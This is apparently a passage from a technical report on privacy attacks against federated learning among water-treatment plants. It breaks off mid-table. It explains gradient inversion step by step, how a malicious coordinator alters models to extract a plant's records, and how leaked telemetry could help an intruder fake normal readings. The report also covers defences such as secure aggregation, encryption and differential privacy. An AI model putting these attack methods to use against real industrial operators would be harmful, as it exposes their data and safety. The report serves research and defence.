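An intruder who controls plant 7's pumps could even carry out the planned manipulation on the real equipment, a few minutes at a time. The sensors would sign true readings, the tank balances would hold, and unaltered software would train on the data. The only error would be describing those minutes as normal operation, and noticing it would take an operator who knew what the pumps were supposed to be doing.

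## What can be reconstructed from a plant's updates?

The ten water plants use federated learning so that their telemetry can stay on site. But each plant calculates its update from that telemetry, and whoever receives the update may be able to reconstruct the telemetry from it. Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can recover. In *No More Guessing*, a malicious coordinator recovered all 2,048 of a participant's records exactly, but several other groups have concluded that such attacks pose little threat in realistic training.

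### Four attacks on private data

| Attack | What the attacker sees | What the attacker learns | Example at a water plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient inversion | One participant's update and the model it started from | Individual training records | The tank levels and flows at one moment |
| Model inversion | The trained model, or only its outputs | Typical features of the training data | What normal operation looks like |
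| Membership inference | The model or the updates, plus a candidate record | Whether that record was in the training data | Whether a leaked recording of an incident came from plant 7 |
| Property inference | Usually the updates | A general fact about a participant's data | Whether plant 7 disinfects with ozone |

The names vary between papers. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) calls the first kind data reconstruction. The Scale-MIA attack also reconstructs data from updates, but its "MIA" stands for "model inversion attack". *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses "MIA" for membership inference. Checking what an attacker sees and learns is safer than relying on the name.

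In the oilfield experiment by Aljumaily and colleagues, a curious coordinator used property inference to estimate what kinds of traffic each site held. Gradient inversion, the subject of most research on leakage from updates, reveals more detail.

### How a gradient reveals a record

In a fully connected layer, each neuron multiplies every input by a weight, adds the results together and then adds a number called the bias. For an input $x$, weights $w$ and bias $b$, the neuron computes $z = w \cdot x + b$. Training measures how the error $L$ responds to each of these parameters:

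$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \delta, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \delta\, x, \qquad \text{where } \delta = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z}$$

Raising the bias by a small amount raises $z$ by the same amount. Raising a weight by a small amount changes $z$ by that amount times the input the weight multiplies. The weight gradient is therefore the bias gradient times the input, so dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient gives the input.

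Suppose a plant trains on one record, a tank level of 3 metres and a flow of 5 cubic metres per hour. One neuron in the first layer has a bias gradient of 0.4 and weight gradients of 1.2 and 2.0. The coordinator calculates

$$\frac{(1.2,\ 2.0)}{0.4} = (3,\ 5)$$

and has the record exactly. The rest of the network doesn't matter, as long as this is the first layer and the bias gradient isn't zero.

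A larger batch mixes the records, because their gradients add up. Suppose a second record, with a level of 8 and a flow of 0, contributes 0.1 to the same bias gradient and (0.8, 0) to the weight gradients. The division now gives

$$\frac{(1.2 + 0.8,\ 2.0 + 0)}{0.4 + 0.1} = (4,\ 4)$$

which is a blend of the two records and never occurred at the plant. (Software usually averages the gradients instead of adding them, but that leaves the ratio unchanged.)

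The coordinator can sometimes separate the records. Many networks use the ReLU function, which switches a neuron off whenever $z$ is negative. A neuron that is off for a record contributes nothing to that record's gradient. If another neuron is on only for the first record, the coordinator can recover that record, (3, 5), exactly from the neuron's gradient. It can then work out what the record contributed to the mixed neuron and subtract it, which leaves (0.8, 0). Dividing this by 0.1 gives (8, 0).

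Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi based their attack on this subtraction, which resembles a method for decoding messages with missing parts. Each record they recover may expose others. To calculate a record's contribution, they need its label, which they infer from the bias gradients. A good fit also confirms that the record is genuine.

A coordinator that only observed honest training used a single gradient to recover 94% to 100% of the images in batches of up to 128. It also recovered a complete batch of 64 rows of tabular data. A coordinator that also altered the model recovered more than 90% of batches of several hundred. Earlier single-round attacks had recovered only about half of a batch of 100, even with full control of the parameters.

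These results require a fully connected first layer with ReLU, a participant that takes only one training step per round, and a model that sorts data into classes. A classifier of network traffic could meet these conditions. The water plants' autoencoder has no classes, so the published attack doesn't apply to it directly, although Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi say the method can extend to other networks.

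### Searching for data that match the gradient

If division gives only a blend, or the first layer has a different structure, the coordinator can search for the data instead. The basic method dates from 2019:

1. The coordinator fills a batch with random readings.
2. It runs them through the same model the plant received and calculates the gradient.
3. It measures how far this gradient is from the one the plant sent.
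4. It changes the readings slightly to reduce the distance, and repeats steps 2 to 4 thousands of times.

If $g$ is the plant's gradient, the coordinator is looking for

$$(\hat{x}, \hat{y}) = \arg\min_{x,\,y}\; D\bigl(\nabla L(x, y),\ g\bigr) + \lambda R(x)$$

where $x$ is the guessed input, $y$ is the guessed label or target, and $D$ is the distance between the two gradients. The term $R$ penalises guesses that look unrealistic, and $\lambda$ sets how much that penalty counts. Attacks on images often penalise large jumps between neighbouring pixels, for example.

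The search can also end at wrong data that produce nearly the right gradient. In *SoK*, a study of gradient inversion (not the poisoning benchmark with the same short title), Du, Hu and colleagues prove that if a batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters, at least one false batch gives the same gradient as the real one.

The water detector in the SWaT experiment has about 100,000 parameters, so each gradient contains about 100,000 numbers. A batch of 128 rows with 51 channels contains only 6,528 numbers, so the gradient's size would not protect the batch from reconstruction. A node's full 4,734 rows contain about 241,000 numbers, too many to determine from one gradient. However, a plant may train on the same telemetry over many rounds, and every update gives the coordinator more information about it. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated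 Learning* (2026) notes that some attacks already exploit leakage that accumulates over several rounds.

### TS-Inverse and a day of electricity use

Most of these attacks target photographs. Meijer, Huang and colleagues (2025) describe *TS-Inverse* as the first study of gradient inversion on forecasting models. Three of their four datasets record electricity use, including half-hourly readings from London smart meters, and the fourth records hourly air quality. Each electricity record contains one day of readings and the next day's, which the model learns to predict.

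A participant takes one gradient step on one batch and sends the gradient to a curious coordinator. The coordinator knows the model's design and parameters, the loss function, the learning rate, the batch size and the length of the series. It also has auxiliary data that resemble the participants' readings. In the experiments, the auxiliary data came from the same dataset as the readings under attack, which favours the attacker, but a utility might well have similar data from customers outside the federation.

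Forecasting makes the search harder because the coordinator has to recover both days. In image classification, by contrast, an attacker can often read the label from the gradient before starting the search.

TS-Inverse first calculates gradients for batches of auxiliary data and trains a second network on them. Given a participant's gradient, this network estimates the range in which the readings probably lie. The attack then searches for data whose gradient is close to the participant's, measured by the sum of the absolute differences (the L1 distance). It penalizes guesses that leave the estimated range, fail to repeat from one day to the next, or stray far from a straight-line trend. If the batch contains only one record, the coordinator can also calculate the second day exactly from the gradient of the last layer.

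Meijer and colleagues measured the results by the symmetric mean absolute percentage error:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{2\,|s_i - \hat{s}_i|}{|s_i| + |\hat{s}_i|}$$

For each of the $N$ readings, this metric divides the difference between the true value $s_i$ and the reconstruction $\hat{s}_i$ by the average of their absolute values. Scores range from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst). A reconstruction of 1.10 for a true reading of 1.00 gives an error of 0.095.

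The table shows the errors on the past day for London smart meters, with one record per batch.

| Forecasting model | Best earlier attack | TS-Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 0.00008 | 0.000006 |
| Convolutional network | 0.027 | 0.00008 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.743 | 0.194 |

For the first two models, the coordinator in effect copied the household's readings. The improvement for the convolutional network is larger than it looks, because TS-Inverse recovered both days, while the earlier attack that scored 0.027 on the past day scored 1.136 on the following one. That attack compared only the directions of the gradients, but the following day's readings, which the model is trained to predict, also affect their length.

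The temporal convolutional network was harder to attack. It combines readings over long periods, and it randomly switches off some neurons during training, so the attacker doesn't know which neurons produced the gradient. Larger batches made the attack harder still. The next table covers a variant of the attack that uses the L1 distance without the penalties.

| Records in the batch | Error on the past day | Error on the following day |
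|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.208 | 0.000002 |
| 2 | 0.278 | 0.244 |
| 4 | 0.777 | 0.539 |

If every reconstructed reading were too high by the same proportion, an error of 0.208 would mean readings about 23% too high, and an error of 0.777 would mean readings more than twice the true values. Each error is an average of three runs whose results differed widely.

The penalties recovered some of the lost accuracy. For batches of four from another electricity dataset, they reduced the error on the past day from 0.515 to 0.124. Meijer and colleagues tried several strengths for each penalty and compared the results with the true readings. A real attacker could tune the penalties only on its auxiliary data, so its reconstructions would probably be somewhat less accurate.

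Models built from gated recurrent units resisted reconstruction best. These networks process a series one step at a time and are designed to discard part of it, so many different series can lead to the same internal state. When the whole model used these units, the attack could not reconstruct the readings in detail, though it still seemed to recover the trend.

Meijer and colleagues tested only one training step per round and no batch larger than four in the experiments they report in detail.

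### Why realistic training makes inversion harder

Researchers began to doubt gradient inversion attacks soon after the first ones appeared. *Evaluating Gradient Inversion Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that some attacks relied on strong assumptions and became much weaker without them.

Du and colleagues examined what happens when a participant takes several training steps before sending its update. The coordinator sees only the total change, although the participant calculated each step from slightly different parameters. The researchers scored reconstructed images by how different they looked from the originals, and treated anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable. For one attack on batches of four small photographs, the score rose from 0.019 after one step to 0.123 after two and 0.252 after eight.

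The stage of training also mattered. One image classifier leaked recognisable pictures only in roughly the first 15 of 100 rounds. Guo and colleagues suggest that later rounds leak less because different images produce similar gradients once a model is well trained, which makes it hard to tell which image produced a given gradient. They also tested FedAvg with several local steps and found the reconstructions unsatisfactory, even when the coordinator knew the participant's training settings and could imitate them.

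In *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025) strengthened the attack before testing it. They still concluded that a curious coordinator using the search method is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-optimised models, even with one image per batch. Only one of the three object detectors they tested leaked, and only when participants trained it in a mode normally used to run a finished model.

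This dispute has already affected a Swedish pilot, described by Valadi and colleagues, in which two healthcare providers jointly trained a model to predict readmission after heart failure. The data protection authority concluded that the model weights might expose sensitive information through gradient inversion, and the providers did not extend the project. The pilot used tables of patient records, however, and Valadi and colleagues leave open whether their image results apply to other data.

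There is good reason to doubt that results from images apply to telemetry, which has far fewer values per record. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values, while a row of SWaT data has 51 and a two-day record from a London smart meter has 96. Du and colleagues themselves found that the attacks work well on data with few dimensions.

An attacker can also learn more from a poor reconstruction of process data than from a poor one of an image. In one example, the attack recovered the outline of a clock but not the time, so the image revealed little. A load curve with the wrong values can still show when a factory starts work.

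In a federation of ten utilities, the coordinator would probably set the participants' learning rate and batch size. Assuming that it knows both may therefore be realistic in industry, although Du and colleagues consider this a strong assumption and argue that coordinators often don't know these values. Newer attacks also target updates that contain several steps. *NL-SME* (2025) reports better reconstructions from such updates, but its tests also used images.

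### When the coordinator alters the model

The sceptics mostly assume a coordinator that follows the protocol. One that changes the model before sending it out can arrange for the records to separate. *No More Guessing* describes how to do this without adding any layers:

1. The coordinator gives every neuron in the first layer the same weights but a different bias. Each neuron then responds only to records whose weighted sum of readings exceeds a certain threshold.
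2. The participant trains on this model and returns its gradient. The coordinator rescales the gradients of two neighbouring neurons and subtracts one from the other. Records above both thresholds cancel out, which leaves those between them.
3. In the next round, the coordinator sets new thresholds within every interval that contained records.
4. Once an interval contains a single record, the coordinator recovers its readings by division. It then searches for the target value that would produce the observed gradient.

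Suppose three records have weighted sums of 12, 17 and 31, and the thresholds are at 10, 20, 30 and 40. The third record is alone in its interval, but the first two are both between 10 and 20. A new threshold at 15 separates them.

The coordinator can use an algebraic test to confirm that the separation has succeeded. The test checks whether the gradient from the old interval is a weighted sum of the gradients from the new, smaller ones. If several records remain together, their relative contributions almost certainly change between rounds and the test fails. Earlier attacks had no such test, which is a problem for tables of numbers because a false row can look as plausible as a real one. After four rounds, the best earlier method had recovered nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and an attacker could not have told them apart.

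The new attack took 11 rounds to recover all 2,048 records in a batch from a US census dataset. The participant had calculated a single gradient over the whole batch, so its size offered no protection.

Several local steps did offer some protection. The participant in the following test had 1,024 records, and the coordinator attacked for 30 rounds.

| Passes through the data per round | Records per step | Steps per round | Correct records recovered | False records |
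|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 512 | 2 | 804 | 182 |
| 1 | 128 | 8 | 560 | 18 |
| 5 | 512 | 10 | 547 | 138 |
| 5 | 128 | 40 | 259 | 27 |

Even after 40 steps, the coordinator recovered a quarter of the data. The low learning rate of 0.0001 probably helped the attacker, because it kept the model from changing much between steps.

Other malicious coordinators add a layer to the model that is designed to separate the training records. Guo and colleagues tested one such attack, Robbing the Fed, which recovered at least 60 of the 64 images in a single batch. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) also describes attacks that extract individual updates from a combined total. One uses logs of who took part in each round. It needs participation to change between rounds, so it would not work on ten plants that train in every round.

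Guo et al. and Du et al. consider malicious coordinators less of a practical threat because participants can detect an altered model. An added layer would be obvious to any plant that compared the model with the agreed design. The attack in *No More Guessing* leaves the design unchanged, but a simple program could detect that all the neurons in the first layer have identical weights. The altered model would also be poor at detecting intrusions. A plant that tested each model on its own telemetry should notice this, except perhaps in the first few rounds, when an honest model also performs badly.

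But participants usually load a new model without such checks, and the fact that they could have detected the attack then doesn't protect them.

### Which conditions decide the outcome

The two sides have mostly tested different situations, so their results conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

| Condition | More leakage | Less leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator's behaviour | Alters the model | Only reads the updates |
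| Training steps per round | One | Dozens |
| Records per step | One or a few | Hundreds |
| First part of the model | Fully connected layer with ReLU | Recurrent units |
| Stage of training | First rounds | Late rounds |
| Coordinator's other data | Similar records | None |

Some conditions matter only for certain attacks. A large batch seriously hinders the search method, but it hardly hinders a coordinator that can set thresholds between the records.

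The SWaT federation runs 74 steps per round with up to 128 rows per step, well beyond the conditions in which a curious coordinator has recovered individual records. A malicious coordinator would have a better chance. *No More Guessing* explains how to extend its attack to models with several numerical outputs. An autoencoder is such a model, so the attack might recover some rows if the autoencoder's first layer is fully connected and uses ReLU.

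No published test of gradient inversion appears to use SWaT, WADI or any other recording from an industrial control system. The electricity data in TS-Inverse are the closest, but each record has only one channel. *No More Guessing* also tested inversion on readings from smartphone motion sensors, and *Gradient Inversion in Federated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the attacks to models that learn to choose actions. Imperatrice and Romano have not yet reported measurements from their smart-grid testbed.

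Industrial telemetry could be harder or easier to recover than these examples. A plant has dozens of channels, and many of its rows are nearly identical, which makes them difficult to separate. But a blend of two readings taken a second apart is almost as useful to an attacker as either one.

Process invariants might help the attacker too. In the prototype by Nijsse and colleagues, the coordinator learns the numbers in each plant's physical rules. It could use them to reject reconstructions in which the flows and the tank level are inconsistent, much as TS-Inverse penalises reconstructions that don't repeat from day to day.

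### What a leak would mean for a plant

A household's load curve shows when people get up, leave the house and go to bed. If each smart meter is a node, the coordinator also knows whose curve it is. Meijer and colleagues point out that European data protection law already prevents utilities from simply pooling such readings.

At a factory, the same kind of curve shows when shifts start, how long a production line stands idle and whether output is rising. A competitor could estimate production rates from motor currents, or costs from energy use. None of this requires reconstructing every reading accurately. The general trend that leaked from the recurrent model might be enough to reveal a night shift.

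Set-points may be easier to recover than individual readings. The division that produced the blend of (4, 4) always returns a weighted combination of the records, with weights that add up to one. If the tank level is 3 metres in every record, the result for that channel is exactly 3, however many records the batch contains. For example, the records (3, 5) and (3, 1), with the same contributions of 0.4 and 0.1 to the bias gradient, give

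$$\frac{0.4 \times (3,\ 5) + 0.1 \times (3,\ 1)}{0.4 + 0.1} = (3,\ 4.2)$$

The reconstruction gives the correct level but the wrong flow. The same holds for an update that sums many steps of ordinary gradient descent, because each step changes the weights in proportion to the inputs. Real tank levels fluctuate around their set-points, so a single neuron would give only an estimate, and a bad one if its bias gradient were close to zero. But the coordinator could compare results from the many neurons in the first layer. This follows from the mathematics of a fully connected first layer and still needs to be tested on plant data.

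Engineers usually convert readings to a scale such as 0 to 1 before training. The coordinator would then recover 0.6, say, and would need the channel's minimum and maximum to convert that to metres. It may already have these if the federation uses one common scale for all its members. Without them, it would still see how the readings changed over time.

Telemetry from normal operation shows someone planning a physical attack what the operators expect to see. An attacker who knows the usual levels, flows and pump cycles can write false readings that look right in the control room, and can choose an hour when a change in flow would seem routine. The intruder at the Polish heat and power plant explored its network for a week before stopping the turbine. Reconstructed telemetry could shorten such preparation, although the intruder would still need a way into the plant.

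## What protects a plant's data, and does it hide fraud as well?

A coordinator needs only the weighted sum of the plants' updates to combine them. Hiding the individual updates from the coordinator therefore prevents it from running a reconstruction attack on any one of them, without disrupting training. But most filters for fraudulent updates examine each update separately, so hiding them also prevents an honest coordinator from using those filters to detect a dishonest plant.

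### Secure aggregation

Suppose plants A, B and C have updates of 2, 5 and 3 for one parameter. Each pair of plants privately agrees on a random number, called a mask. One plant adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it.

| Plant | Update | Mask of A and B | Mask of A and C | Mask of B and C | Sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +7 | +4 | | 13 |
| B | 5 | −7 | | +1 | −1 |
| C | 3 | | −4 | −1 | −2 |
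| Sum | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The coordinator receives 13, −1 and −2. It can't work out the updates from these, but the masks cancel and the sum is still 10.

Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) developed this method for phones in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*. They round updates to whole numbers and let sums wrap around at a fixed limit, as hours do on a clock. A masked value is then equally likely to be any number in the range, so on its own it reveals nothing about the update. According to *DisAgg* (2026), the rounding reduces accuracy almost not at all if the range is large enough.

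Each pair of plants derives one short secret from their public keys and uses it to start identical random number generators, so they don't have to exchange a mask for every parameter. The public keys travel through the coordinator, which could substitute its own and learn the masks. Bonawitz and colleagues accepted this risk because phones have no certificates. The water plants have certificates, so they can sign their public keys.

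Masking only modestly increases the data each plant sends. For ten plants with a 100,000-parameter detector, Bonawitz and colleagues' formula gives an increase of about 26% per plant.

Suppose plant C loses its connection before it sends anything. The coordinator adds 13 and −1 and gets 12 instead of 7, because the masks that A and B share with C haven't been cancelled. To prepare for this, each plant splits its secret into shares beforehand and gives one to every other plant. Rebuilding the secret takes a set number of shares, and any smaller number reveals nothing about it. The surviving plants send the coordinator their shares of C's secret, which it uses to rebuild the secret, work out the leftover 5 and subtract it.

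This repair would expose C's update if C were only slow. Once the coordinator knows C's masks, it can recover the update from a late message of −2, since −2 + 5 = 3. Each plant therefore adds another mask of its own and splits that into shares as well. The survivors release C's pairwise masks if C dropped out, or C's own mask if C finished, but never both.

A coordinator could lie, telling some plants that C had dropped out and others that it had finished. Bonawitz and colleagues guard against this by raising the number of shares required from just over half of the participants to two-thirds, or to four-fifths if the coordinator can also read some participants' memory. At four-fifths, a round with ten plants stops if three are offline.

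### What the sum of ten updates reveals

Applications usually require at least 100 to 10,000 participants in each sum, according to *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023). Ten plants are far below that. In a federation of two, such as Siemens' factories in Amberg and Erlangen, each member could subtract its own update from the sum to get the other's.

*How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) estimated how much the sum reveals about one participant's images. The leakage per round was roughly inversely proportional to the number of participants, and relative leakage dropped below about 0.1% with more than 20. Leakage also grows with the number of rounds, according to the summary of this work in *ACCESS-FL* (2024). These are averages, and *Differentially Private Federated Learning without Noise Addition* (2024) notes that an average gives no worst-case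 guarantee. A plant's only recording of a rare fault might be such a case.

Attacks on sums have had mixed success. In *Federated Art Chase*, Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) trained the last layer of a network that recognises sketches, then tried to count how many examples of each class the participants held. They got 87.5% of the counts right with one participant but 75% with five or ten, which was worse than assuming equal numbers in every class. *SRATTA* (2023) recovered records from the combined models of a small federation and sorted them by owner.

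The results may differ because SRATTA requires a fully connected first layer, where dividing one gradient by another can recover whole records, whereas Perifanis and Pavlidis shared only the last layer. An autoencoder for telemetry could easily have such a first layer.

The sum reveals more about individual plants when some miss rounds. If plant C is absent and the sum falls from 10 to 7, the coordinator can guess that C usually contributes about 3. *Gradient Disaggregation* (2021) uses participation records in this way to separate individual updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) found that an attacker can infer more by separating only a few informative features than by trying to recover the whole update. Ten plants could avoid this leak by training only when all of them are online, but they would have to cancel more rounds.

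A malicious coordinator can recover a single plant's update more easily by sending different models to different participants. Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021), in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, showed that adding participants doesn't prevent this. For example, if nine of ten plants receive a model whose neurons are all switched off, they return updates of zero, and the sum equals the tenth plant's update.

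Bell and colleagues recommend that participants compare hashes of their models before continuing. If the hashes pass through the coordinator, the plants should sign them. This check exposes a coordinator that sends different models to different plants, but not one that sends every plant the same manipulated model. *Hear No Evil* (Wang and Li, 2025) describes attacks of the second kind that aim to work despite secure aggregation, large batches and repeated local steps. Even if such an attack works, the coordinator may not know which plant a recovered record came from.

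### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer add numbers without decrypting them. In the simplest arrangement, all ten plants share a key that the coordinator doesn't have. The coordinator adds the encrypted updates and returns the encrypted total, which the plants decrypt. But if one plant gives the coordinator the key, the coordinator can read every plant's updates.

Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, avoid a shared key. Participant $i$ encrypts its update $x_i$ with its own secret key $s_i$:

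$$y_i = A s_i + e_i + \Delta x_i$$

Here $A$ is a public matrix, $e_i$ is a random error and $\Delta$ is a scaling factor much larger than the total error. (In this formula $\Delta$ is not an update.) Adding the encrypted updates gives

$$\sum_i y_i = A \sum_i s_i + \sum_i e_i + \Delta \sum_i x_i$$

Someone who knows only the sum of the keys can subtract the first term, round away the errors and recover the sum of the updates. The participants therefore need secure aggregation only for their keys, which are much shorter than their updates.

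How much data encryption adds depends on the design. Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues (2021), in *RoFL*, measured 664 kB for 8,192 parameters with one form of homomorphic encryption, about 20 times the size of the same parameters stored as ordinary four-byte numbers. Bell and colleagues pack several parameters into each encrypted number. With 1,000 participants and 262,144 parameters, each participant sent 1,111 kB, compared with 705 kB unencrypted.

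Encrypting about 16,000 parameters with Armadillo took roughly 0.16 seconds on one core of a recent Apple processor. At that rate, encrypting the water detector's parameters would take about a second. A small gateway would be slower but should still be fast enough for overnight training.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Federated Learning Framework for Defending Against Gradient Inversion Attacks*, call the overhead of cryptographic protection prohibitive, especially for large networks. This is more convincing for a large model, such as one used for visual inspection. At Armadillo's 32 bytes per parameter, each plant would have to send 320 MB per round for a model with ten million parameters, and Armadillo's own tests stop at about 16,000 parameters.

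### Differential privacy

Encryption and masks hide the messages but, as *Privacy-preserving federated tensor decomposition of single-cell immune data* (2026) notes, they put no limit on what the released result reveals. Differential privacy does. It requires that any outcome be almost as likely without a given record as with it. For a training procedure $M$, any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one record, and any set of outcomes $S$:

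$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S] + \delta$$

$\delta$ is a small allowance for failure, such as one in 100,000. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. Suppose an attacker initially believes there is a 50% chance that a particular recording was in plant 7's training data. The table shows how certain the result could make the attacker if we ignore $\delta$.

| $\varepsilon$ | Largest ratio between the probabilities | Attacker's certainty, at most |
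|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% |
| 4 | 55 | 98% |
| 6.3 | 545 | 99.8% |

These are upper limits, and real attacks may achieve much less. *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025) cites NIST guidance that treats values up to 1 as strong privacy.

Clipping and random noise together provide the privacy guarantee. Clipping limits the length of each contribution to $C$, so that none stands out too far. Random noise, added to every parameter with a standard deviation of $zC$, then hides whether any one contribution was present. Privacy loss accumulates over training. *Differentially Private Federated Learning With Time-Adaptive Privacy Spending* (2025) shows that more rounds don't always improve accuracy, because a fixed limit on the total loss leaves less for each round.

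A plant can protect single records by clipping each record's gradient and adding noise at every training step. For telemetry this may protect very little, because neighbouring rows are nearly identical. Even if the noise hides whether the 3:00:00 reading was in the data, it doesn't hide a tank level that appears in every row or the existence of a night shift.

Protecting the whole plant would hide those facts too, but it requires clipping each plant's entire update and adding enough noise to conceal any one of them. With $n$ plants and $d$ parameters, the noise in the average has a length of about

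$$\frac{z\,C\sqrt{d}}{n}$$

For $z = 1$ and 100,000 parameters, the noise would be 32 times as long as the largest permitted update with ten plants, and 3% as long with ten thousand smart meters. Whole-member protection is therefore realistic for the meters but would probably ruin the water plants' detector.

If the coordinator adds the noise, the plants must trust it with their real updates. In distributed differential privacy, which *DisAgg* recommends combining with secure aggregation, each plant adds a small part of the noise before masking, and only the sum contains the full amount. If three dishonest plants out of ten leave out or subtract their parts, the remaining noise has 84% of the intended standard deviation.

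### How much accuracy the noise costs

The closest test to the water plants' task is in *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026). The detector's F1 score fell from 0.954 without noise to 0.738 at $\varepsilon = 1$, even after the researchers adjusted the learning rate to the noise. With a fixed learning rate, its performance nearly collapsed.

A measure of how evenly the detector treated different classes of traffic fell from 0.750 to 0.205; the paper considers 0.8 acceptable. An operator who saw a tolerable overall score might not notice that the detector did much worse on some classes. At $\varepsilon = 3$ the measure was 0.516 without attackers and 0.509 when attackers altered their updates, so the noise lowered it far more than the fraud did.

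Noise can also remove the reason for joining a federation. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), participants predicted stock-market data with 71% accuracy when they trained alone and 58% when they trained together with strong noise. *Private Federated Learning for High-dimensional Time Series* (2026) found that a federation may do no better than a single participant under a strict privacy limit, but clearly does better under a looser one. *Federated Learning Architecture* (2026) divided the same data among 3, 5 and 10 participants, and accuracy fell and $\varepsilon$ rose as the number of participants increased.

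*FedSecureFormer* (2025) is better evidence that tiny amounts of noise are harmless than that privacy requires little loss of performance. It reports a loss of only 4% for an intrusion detector in connected vehicles at a stated $\varepsilon$ of 6.3, but its noise multiplier was 0.001, which by standard accounting gives a vastly larger $\varepsilon$. When the multiplier exceeded 0.5, performance dropped significantly.

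The loss of accuracy also depends on the privacy method. In Guo and colleagues' tests with 20 participants and $\varepsilon = 4$, a standard private version of FedAvg reduced accuracy on handwritten characters from 73% to 35%, while another private method, PPSGD, reached 71%. But on small colour photographs, PPSGD reached only 52%, compared with 70% for ordinary FedAvg.

It is hard to say how much privacy protection a plant gets for a given loss of accuracy. Meijer and colleagues note that studies of private load forecasting compared privacy budgets and accuracy without running any attacks.

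### Cheaper obstacles to reconstruction

A plant can make reconstruction harder without cryptography or noise by using larger batches and more local steps. These measures work well against a curious coordinator and have little downside, so they are worth using. They are much weaker against a malicious coordinator like the one in *No More Guessing*.

Compression gives a plant's data limited protection. If the plant sends only the largest 10% of its 100,000 gradient values, the coordinator still has 10,000 numbers from which to reconstruct a batch of 6,528 numbers. It can search for a batch that would produce a matching gradient, comparing only the gradient values it received.

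Sharing only part of the model removes some information, but not necessarily the sensitive part. In Perifanis and Pavlidis's study, participants shared only the last layer, 1.3% of the network. After a single training step, this revealed which classes a participant had, because the gradient for a class's bias can be negative only if the batch contains that class. The attack recovered the complete set of labels only with a well-chosen setting. The reconstructed drawings resembled typical members of their class, not the private drawings.

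HyperFL++, a framework that Guo and colleagues published in November 2026, keeps more of the model private. Each participant's network has a feature extractor, which turns the input into features, and a classifier, which uses them to make the decision. A separate network, called a hypernetwork, generates the feature extractor's parameters from a private list of 128 numbers. The participant sends only the hypernetwork's parameters to the coordinator. The private list and the classifier stay on site, so the coordinator lacks two things it needs to calculate the gradient a guessed image would produce.

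Guo and colleagues tried to reconstruct 50 images, one per batch. On a scale where 1 means identical to the original, reconstructions of handwritten characters scored 0.89 under FedAvg and 0.23 under HyperFL++. With 20 participants, HyperFL++ also raised accuracy from 73% to 78%. It cut the number of parameters each participant sent by 40% but roughly doubled the computation per round.

These are good results against one well-known attack from 2020. Guo and colleagues argue that a search for the missing parts would be practically impossible, but they didn't test a malicious coordinator or an attack designed for HyperFL++. They also give no measurable limit like $\varepsilon$. The method would need changes for the water plants, whose autoencoder has no classifier to keep private. It would also make fraud harder to find, because a coordinator without the private parts can't run a plant's model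 on test data.

### The filters lose sight of the updates

In the three-plant example, suppose plant C sends an update of −97 instead of 3. After masking, this becomes −102, which looks as random to the coordinator as any other masked value. The three updates now sum to −90, so the coordinator can see that something is wrong, but not which plant caused it. If C sends −1, the sum is 6, which looks normal.

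The median, Krum and FLTrust need to see individual updates, so they don't work on masked ones. *SAFELearning* (2021) notes that an attacker can therefore submit any erroneous parameters. Secure aggregation can also hide the record counts, since FedAvg needs only their sum, so a plant could claim nine times as many records as it has without anyone seeing it.

Certificates, attestation and checks of telemetry against process invariants still work with secure aggregation because they don't require access to individual updates. The coordinator can also test the combined model, although this test easily misses a blind spot. The remaining gap is an update that a plant alters after honest training, because the telemetry check misses the change and FLTrust can't be used on updates hidden by secure aggregation.

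Differential privacy causes a milder version of the problem if plants add the noise themselves. The noise spreads honest updates further apart, which makes a careful attacker harder to detect. Clipping limits enlarged updates, but an attacker can skip it on its own machine, so somebody else has to enforce it. Privacy and protection against fraud can still be combined. *Cellular Traffic Prediction via Byzantine-robust Asynchronous Federated Learning* (2025) used privacy noise together with a robust method. Its forecasts improved as the privacy setting became looser, but beyond a certain point there was little further gain.

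### Proofs that a hidden update is small enough

A plant can prove that the norm of its masked update is within an agreed limit without revealing the update. It sends a cryptographic commitment to each value, which hides the value and prevents the plant from changing it later, and a zero-knowledge proof that the committed values are within the limit. This makes norm clipping possible again, but not the median or Krum.

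RoFL, by Lycklama and colleagues, was an early design of this kind. On a 16-processor cloud machine, a node took 5.5 seconds to produce the proof for 8,192 parameters, and the coordinator took 0.57 seconds to check it. The commitments and the proof took up about 1.6 MB. The water detector has 12 times as many parameters, so each plant would need about a minute and 19 MB per round.

ACORN uses much shorter proofs. A laptop can process 250,000 parameters in under 80 seconds, which would be ample for the water detector. One version, ACORN-detect, detects cheating but then has to abandon the round, so a single dishonest plant could stop training indefinitely. ACORN-robust identifies the cheating plant and removes its contribution, but requires more messages. Armadillo also removes cheaters' contributions, with fewer exchanges.

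| | RoFL | ACORN-detect | ACORN-robust | Armadillo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
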